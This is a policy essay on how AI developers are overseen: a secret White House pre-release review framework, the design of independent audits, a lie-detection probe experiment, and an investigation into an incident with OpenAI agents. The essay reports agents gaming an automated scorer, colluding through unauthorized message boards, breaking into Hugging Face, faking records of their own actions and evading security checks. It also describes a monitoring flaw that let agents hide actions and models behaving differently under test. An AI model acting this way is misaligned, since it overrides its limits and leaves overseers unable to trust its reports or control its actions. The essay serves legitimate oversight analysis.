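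The hackers may have had access to surveys of the plants' chemicals, assessments of their weak points, site security plans, user accounts, and personal details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism. CISA found no evidence that they took any of it, though this finding depends on the investigators' ability to detect copying. The agency had encrypted the files and said that the hackers did not have access to the keys. CISA notified the companies in June, about five months after the break-in.

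Congress had let the chemical-security program's legal authority lapse in July 2023. CISA could no longer require the plants to submit this information, but it still held their old submissions six months later. A deletion rule like the one in Article 78 might have reduced the exposure, though officials who expected Congress to revive the program would have argued they still needed the files.

Collecting AI developers' secrets in one place would create a similar risk. Suppose five developers each have a 4 percent chance of a serious data theft every year. On average, 0.2 developers lose their secrets each year. If all five also give copies to one agency with the same 4 percent risk, that average roughly doubles, and a single break-in at the agency exposes all five. The agency might have better security than the companies, but even CISA, the government's own cybersecurity specialist, has been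 breached.

Officials can reduce the risk of theft by collecting less information. For example, a government tester can examine a safeguard on the developer's own computers and take away only a description of the result, without a copy of the safeguard. However, the agency then has less evidence if the developer later disputes the findings.

### The unpublished White House framework

Encryption and deletion don't stop the government itself from withholding information that the public needs. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of powerful AI models before their release. It directed CISA, the National Security Agency and the Treasury to develop criteria for which models count as "covered frontier models", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Developers could give the government access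 to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Under the order, "trusted partners" would also get the model before the general public, and officials could not turn the framework into a licensing requirement.

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left other firms, researchers and American allies to guess how the reviews would work.

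The White House argued that its national-security tests could contain classified information. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the tests, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to hide its capabilities. But it doesn't explain why the rest of the framework has to be secret. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

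Secrecy could also make the reviews less effective. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement "de facto licensing" behind closed doors. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The groups argued that secrecy would entrench the largest labs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview.

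Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed FOIA requests on August 7 and sued four federal agencies and offices on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order called for classifying only the method for deciding which models it covers, not the 30-day review or the choice of trusted partners. The group also pointed out that officials had reportedly shown the framework to private companies, which suggested that it was not classified.

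On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. The refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government did provide an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes:

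| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a letter to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

FOIA's Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". If the framework was already classified when officials briefed the companies, the people in the room should have had clearances. Officials may instead have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows classification after a FOIA request only under extra conditions, including review of each document by senior officials. The public description of the index does not show when the framework was classified.

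Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with it. That law seems an odd fit for a policy that officials wrote themselves, though parts of it might draw on such information.

The government also cited Exemption 5 to withhold the framework. This exemption protects presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberations, so that officials can discuss options frankly. The protection for deliberations normally ends when an agency adopts a document as its policy, because people are entitled to know the rules the government is applying. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. Withholding the draft executive order under Exemption 5 is more ordinary, but the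 government identified that draft as the record covering its legal authority for the reviews, so the public can't see the legal basis for them either.

Exemption 4 appears in the last row because the names of the trusted partners came from customer lists that AI companies had given the government in confidence. The argument for withholding the names is probably strong after *Argus Leader*, since companies commonly keep customer lists private. A rule meant to protect companies' commercial secrets therefore also hides which organizations the government cleared for early access to powerful AI. A court could reject some of these claims after reading the records in private, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed for its November 6 report.

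The index is still the most detailed official account of the framework. It lists the document's title (*Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models*), length and date, but none of its terms.

The White House has been more open about a separate agreement with AI companies. On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes. The White House later announced deadlines for some of these commitments, the last of which is January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A new interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about February 1, within 120 days of its creation on October 4. Neither the accord nor the deadlines show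 how the government reviews models before release.

### How officials could use what they know

Secrecy laws mostly stop officials from passing companies' information to outsiders, and do much less to stop officials from using it themselves. Suppose an official learns that a developer will delay its next model. The Trade Secrets Act would make it risky for her to warn a friend at a rival company, but she could instead speed up the review of the rival's model without revealing anything.

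Such favors are worth having because early access is valuable. If two banks use the same software and a new model can find a flaw in it, a bank that is a trusted partner might have 30 days to find and repair the flaw, while the other gets the model on the same day as criminals. Giving some organizations a head start can be good policy, because hospitals and power companies need time to prepare. But without the list of partners or the selection criteria, the second bank can't tell whether officials left it out for a good reason.

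Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the risk of favoritism is real because the administration has already set companies against one another for favorable treatment and retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. This account comes from Protect Democracy, which is suing the administration and hasn't produced evidence that officials chose any trusted partner corruptly. Its strongest example of government leverage is from June, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive and the company suspended worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. At first, access to Mythos 5 returned only for an undisclosed set of trusted partners. The department lifted the controls on June 30. A company that has seen this may feel pressure to agree to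 the next voluntary request.

Officials could also use confidential knowledge to increase their own power. Suppose government testers learn that an unreleased model can find ways to break into most phones. They could tell the phone makers, or keep quiet and let an intelligence agency read people's messages. A president might use the same capability against journalists or political opponents. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access to powerful AI among the main ways a small group could seize control of a state. This risk exists even if the White House framework has no such purpose, because later officials would inherit the same access and secrecy.

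Government testers who answer to political leaders could also be pressured to soften their findings. The US testing center formerly called CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes critics' fear that the center's findings "could be altered or muted". Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both could be true, but if the center published nothing, the public still couldn't tell whether anyone had changed its conclusions, even if it were well funded.

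One remedy is to give the information to several bodies that don't report to the same person. If the Commerce Department, a congressional committee and the UK's AI Security Institute all receive the same test results, an official who wants to suppress a finding has to persuade all three to keep quiet. But each copy gives hackers another target, as the five-developer example showed. It would be safer to share the finding widely and keep the exploit code or weapon details with one specialist agency.

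Legislative oversight is the most established way to check secret programs. FOIA states that its exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and committees can hear classified evidence in closed sessions. But these powers check secrecy only when Congress uses them. Democrats pressed the White House over the framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), but they were in the minority in both houses and could not issue subpoenas on their own. A law requiring the administration to brief the senior members of both parties would make oversight depend less on who won the last election.

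Timed publication would let the public check the reviews later without giving away the tests. The US government has done something similar with software flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw an agency has found or keep it for spying. The White House published the process's charter in 2017, including the criteria and the agencies involved, but kept individual decisions secret. This let the public at least debate whether the criteria were right, while revealing little to hackers.

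The government could likewise publish the AI framework now, with any classified test methods removed, and publish the results of each review when the model goes on sale. By then, everyone else can buy the model, so the names of the trusted partners reveal much less about who has a head start. Developers might still want to keep their customers' names private. If the government announced the publication date before collecting the lists of partners, developers could ask their customers' permission first. *Monsanto* suggests that developers who had this notice would have little claim to compensation.

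## Independent auditors: what access they get and what it lets them establish

An independent auditor can read what a developer leaves out of its public documents, and doesn't work for a government that might want to change the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the job as using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper notes that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defenses. AI developers could do the same, but what an auditor can establish depends heavily on the terms she and the developer agree on before she starts.

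### From scope to private findings

Before an audit begins, the auditor and the developer agree on its scope, meaning the questions the auditor will try to answer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it gave the model extra training to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR (2025) reviewed the experiment's methods under a scope it described as intentionally narrow. METR could judge whether OpenAI had run a good experiment, but not whether the company was managing its risks well in general.

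In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its internal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

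In testing, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

Auditors give their findings to the developer in private. METR sent 17 recommendations on the gpt-oss experiment to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. In the monitoring pilot, outside auditors found that the monitoring was weak. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

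Findings also go out of date. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, but the researchers assessed it as it stood on July 21. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Kinds of access

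Take the earlier example of a model that switches off part of its monitoring and hides what it did. An auditor could learn different things about this from different kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor could learn | What might mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Whether the model does it again in a similar situation | The model may behave better when it recognizes a test |
| Raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do | What it was trying to achieve | It may not write down its real reasons |
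| Internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer | Whether there are signs of deception that its words don't show | A lie detector may miss unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Training data | Whether training rewarded similar behavior | A pattern in the data may not be the cause |
| Logs | How often it happened and how long it lasted | Entries may be missing, or the model may have changed them |
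| Documents | What the company's rules required and who approved the work | Staff may not follow the rules |
| Staff interviews | Who noticed, what they did, and which other records exist | The company may choose who talks to her |

Outputs are the easiest for auditors to get, but a model may adjust them to its audience. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported giving models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models reasoned at greater length and answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones don't, so an auditor who reads the reasoning may no longer be able to tell when a model is adjusting to who is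 asking.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Logs of real use show what a model has already done, but to learn what it might do next, an auditor has to test it in new situations.

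Chiodo also thinks access to people matters more than access to data, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask "can't get anything done". An employee can tell the auditor which ten documents matter, or that a log stopped recording in May. Interviews are less useful if the company controls who speaks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, agreed in November to work inside OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the staff members Apollo's team can interview.

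Apollo's plan shows why an auditor often needs several kinds of access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not elicit such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Assessing the first claim requires training data. Assessing the third requires logs, because a model could pass every test Apollo gave it and still have attempted subversion during earlier internal use.

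An auditor might discover that training often rewarded a model for getting around restrictions, but this wouldn't show that the rewards caused the behavior, because the model might have behaved the same way without them. To find out, the developer can remove that part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears. METR has said such experiments, known as ablations, would help the most thorough investigations. They would be expensive for a large model, and an outside auditor could hardly run one without the developer's computers.

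### Four levels of assurance

Audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how confident outsiders can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels don't measure how safe a developer is, so a thorough audit could establish with high assurance that a developer's security is terrible.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, she sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3 she must assume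 even less, and at AAL-4 she can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

For example, suppose a developer says it monitors all its internal agents. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor and report that it catches most bad behavior. At AAL-2, she might also compare the company's computing records with the monitor's logs and find a team whose agents are not monitored. To reach AAL-4, she would have to show that the company had not prepared a false set of records for her.

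Developers worry that the deeper access needed for higher levels will expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyze it and give the auditors a summary. The auditors would have to trust the AI system, which the Hugging Face investigators found to be a serious problem.

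Every audit possible today therefore depends to some degree on the company's honesty, so it is important to know which kinds of access would help an auditor notice false evidence.

### An experiment on access, data and computing

Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They also tested whether an auditor can make up for poor access with more data or computing power, a question that gets less attention. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to stand in for the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model's inner workings the probe had access to, how many queries it learned from, and how large it was (their measure of computing power). They ran each combination 64 times.

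| Task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and computing |
| Detect manipulated evidence | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one internal layer |

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two categories, such as people likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. If it predicts that 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women will repay, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which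 makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the outputs, and an auditor with enough of them can calculate it.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, its score stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it.

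Access to internals improved the score. On average across the different amounts of data and computing, seeing the raw number behind the prediction added 0.08, and seeing the layer of the network closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. With all of this access, the average score was roughly 0.7, which is much better than guessing but would still leave an auditor wrong about many individual responses.

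For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion weights. They trained the probe on cases in which someone had instructed the model to lie. Access to the layer closest to the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 it scored without the layer on 3,000 transcripts, thirty times as many. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

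These detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For one type of lie, the scores for two of the models fell to about 0.5. More data sometimes lowered the scores on new lies, perhaps because the probe became too specialized in the lies it was trained on. The lower scores are more relevant to an auditor, who would mostly be looking for deception that nobody has labeled in advance.

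The small classifiers each took five numbers as input and gave a yes-or-no answer, while a frontier agent can run for days, write its own programs and leave millions of words of records. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe using their knowledge of which responses were manipulated, but a real auditor has no list of a developer's past deceptions. Their simulated developer also used a simple deception. It swapped one genuine response for another and didn't try to forge internal activations that would match the auditor's query. The experiment didn't include documents, logs or interviews, which auditors often use to catch false statements.

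A regulator therefore can't use these numbers to decide how much access to require at OpenAI or Anthropic. The manipulation result does apply more generally, because no amount of testing can reveal a swap if the outputs contain no trace of it. It also limits the bargaining that Goyal and colleagues hope for, in which an auditor who can't see a model's internals asks for more data or computing instead. That substitution would work well for an auditor measuring fairness, but poorly for one who suspected the company of giving her false evidence.

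An auditing game from 2025 supports the same conclusion. In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective and challenge teams to discover it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The training data may have mattered more than the weights, or the winning team may have been more skilled, and this kind of comparison can't rule out either explanation. The players also knew that there was something to find, whereas auditors at a real company don't know this and have to decide when to stop looking.

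### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation tested outside access on a real incident. OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood on July 29, 2026, eight days after announcing its agents' role in the incident. That evening, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, went to OpenAI's offices for a planned two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They published their findings on August 26.

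In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) list the seven questions they agreed to answer: which models took part, what instructions those models had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them to misbehave.

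The investigation's scope left out a great deal. It officially covered June 26 to July 13, but almost all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, although OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. They also did not examine the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would work. They could not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

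The investigators would have struggled to answer that last question anyway, because they could not run the main model involved. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after an attack on another company, but it meant the investigators could only study what the model had already done.

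The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. It also gave them a full copy of the message board, but only late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell what was missing.

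On the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

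On August 3, between the first two visits, the investigators proposed that OpenAI provide fuller data. They also offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps in their report, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take much longer. After the 30 percent estimate, OpenAI collected a larger set with a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. On the third visit it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Of 100 random messages, the investigators could now trace 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely writer. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

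The extra data changed the team's findings. It learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some records of their own actions. Cotra said the team understood the complex way the agents had organized themselves only on its last day in the offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received an honest report that missed both findings.

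The investigators could measure what was missing because they had two sets of records to compare. With only the transcripts, they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the set was complete. They still relied on some of OpenAI's statements, including that it had not removed anything from the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

### Using AI to investigate AI

The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Even six days of reading would have covered very little of this, so they left most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. OpenAI gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000, and raised the limit on how fast they could use it tenfold between the first visit and the third. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI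 researchers in some depth.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts often accepted the rogue agents' accounts of their own actions. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous". The analysts also produced well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to check. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they say they can't rule it out.

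The investigation by Wijk and colleagues suggests that auditors need more time, and a model that had no part in the incident. They say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the investigation was a real-world test of the idea that people could use AI against a rogue AI, and that the idea "came up short", but one rushed investigation with one model is too little evidence for that conclusion.

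### What the investigators found

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they left one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI had told them to break into programs using particular software flaws, but the test's designers had mistakenly included flaws that couldn't be used to break in. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to fool it.

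The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early reports had said that they did it to steal the answers. The evidence for the investigators' account is good but not conclusive. An AI analyst studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

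Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread quickly joined in. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained faked records of the agent's actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they warn that better ones would have been harder to spot. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer and often thought about evading automated security checks, but they rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. This complicates the argument over whether they deceived their developer in SB 53's sense.

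Some of this went beyond what OpenAI was willing to publish. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's own report, released the same day, omitted the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't reproduce the prompt either, but they reported that it clearly told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned them that they would fail if they used another method. Readers could therefore rule out that OpenAI had told its agents to win by any means.

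OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed figures such as the length of the transcripts and some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing its intellectual property. The investigators marked these gaps and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the seven questions, but it doesn't help readers understand why the model was so persistent, because the missing details about its training might be part of the explanation.

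### Whether it was a real inquiry

The investigators praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still running, answering their questions, and sharing more data than it had first offered. They said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations, and OpenAI called it an important precedent for the industry.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and is Greenblatt's boss, told reporters that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably revealed more about how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, even though their owners also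 care about intellectual property. Mother Jones called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", noting how much of the analysis the researchers had left to AI agents.

METR had set its own standard in July, just before the investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what it said outside researchers would need:

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
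|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or the environments to reconstruct them | Nearly complete transcripts, from the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

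METR also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. In six days, the investigators produced a detailed and mostly well-supported account of one week, but not an independent view on whether OpenAI had fixed anything, which customers and officials probably needed more. The investigators say plainly that they didn't examine this, so the main danger is in how others use the report. If a company truthfully says that outsiders investigated its incident, many people will assume that the outsiders also checked the repairs.

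More time alone would not have solved this, because the scope excluded the questions the critics cared about most. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The agreements OpenAI signed with four groups in November provide less than that, but they extend access in some respects. METR will be able to test saved copies of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and read its training records. The Hugging Face investigators could do neither with the main model. METR's assessment will cover only that run, which OpenAI acknowledged is less than METR had proposed.

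## Who pays the auditor and who controls the report

In November 2026 OpenAI chose the four groups that would assess it, agreed on the scope of the work with each, and kept the right to redact confidential information from their reports. A developer with that much control can bias an audit in its favor even if the auditors are completely honest.

### How an honest audit becomes biased

Suppose five auditors would score a developer's monitoring at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 out of 100, and the correct score is 50. The developer knows from their earlier reports which auditor is the most lenient, so it hires her and the public sees a 60. She has done nothing wrong, and someone who checked her work would find no trace of the bias, because it came from the developer's choice of auditor.

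Auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI auditing with bond rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted.

Concern for its reputation is a limited check on an auditor, because only mistakes that come to light do any damage. The usual argument for relying on this check is that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any single fee, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after signing off on the books of the energy company Enron. But the threat of ruin didn't stop Andersen from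 signing. Enron also ran out of money, which is hard to hide, whereas years might pass before anyone noticed that an auditor had overlooked a weak safeguard at an AI company.

The contract determines what the auditor may examine and publish. Reuters saw a contract with wording that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but in an AI audit the confidential information is often the evidence for the auditor's findings.

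An auditor that wants a developer to invite it back also has a reason to soften its criticism, especially when there are few other developers to audit. An accounting firm that loses one of 400 clients loses 0.25% of its clients, while an AI auditor that loses access to one of the four leading developers can no longer study a quarter of them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they watch their words "because we want them to let us back in."

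### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment with environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

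The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 on the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could no longer reward a friendly report.
- An independent team went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and measured the emissions again. The economists call these repeat visits back-checks.
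- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms.

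The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants on the old system, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the drop.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so they couldn't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee or the back-checks. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

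Central payment is probably the easiest option. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, but few groups can audit a frontier developer, and each additional auditor is another group that knows the developer's secrets. Developers would also want to exclude auditors with ties to a rival, which could bring the bias back. In the example of the five scores, a lottery among all five auditors gives an average score of 50. If the developer can exclude two auditors without giving a reason, it excludes the two harshest, and the average rises to 55. A developer should therefore have to justify each exclusion to whoever runs the lottery.

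Back-checks work when the auditor's findings can be measured again. A second team could repeat a sample of an AI auditor's tests, or recount how many flagged sessions the staff had read. It couldn't verify an opinion that the company's monitoring is adequate in the same way, and two competent auditors might honestly disagree about that.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding the limit, so a truthful report could lead to a penalty for a polluter. Many AI audit reports go in full only to the developer. In that case, the public would learn more about the risks if auditors had better incentives, but developers might not change their behavior.

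### The Frontier Risk Report

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments and relies on donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months before its August 2026 funding update. But it still needs the companies to give it access, and they also let it use their models for free. Its largest assessment so far therefore gives some idea of how much influence a developer keeps when it isn't paying the auditor.

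METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on May 19, describes an assessment that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

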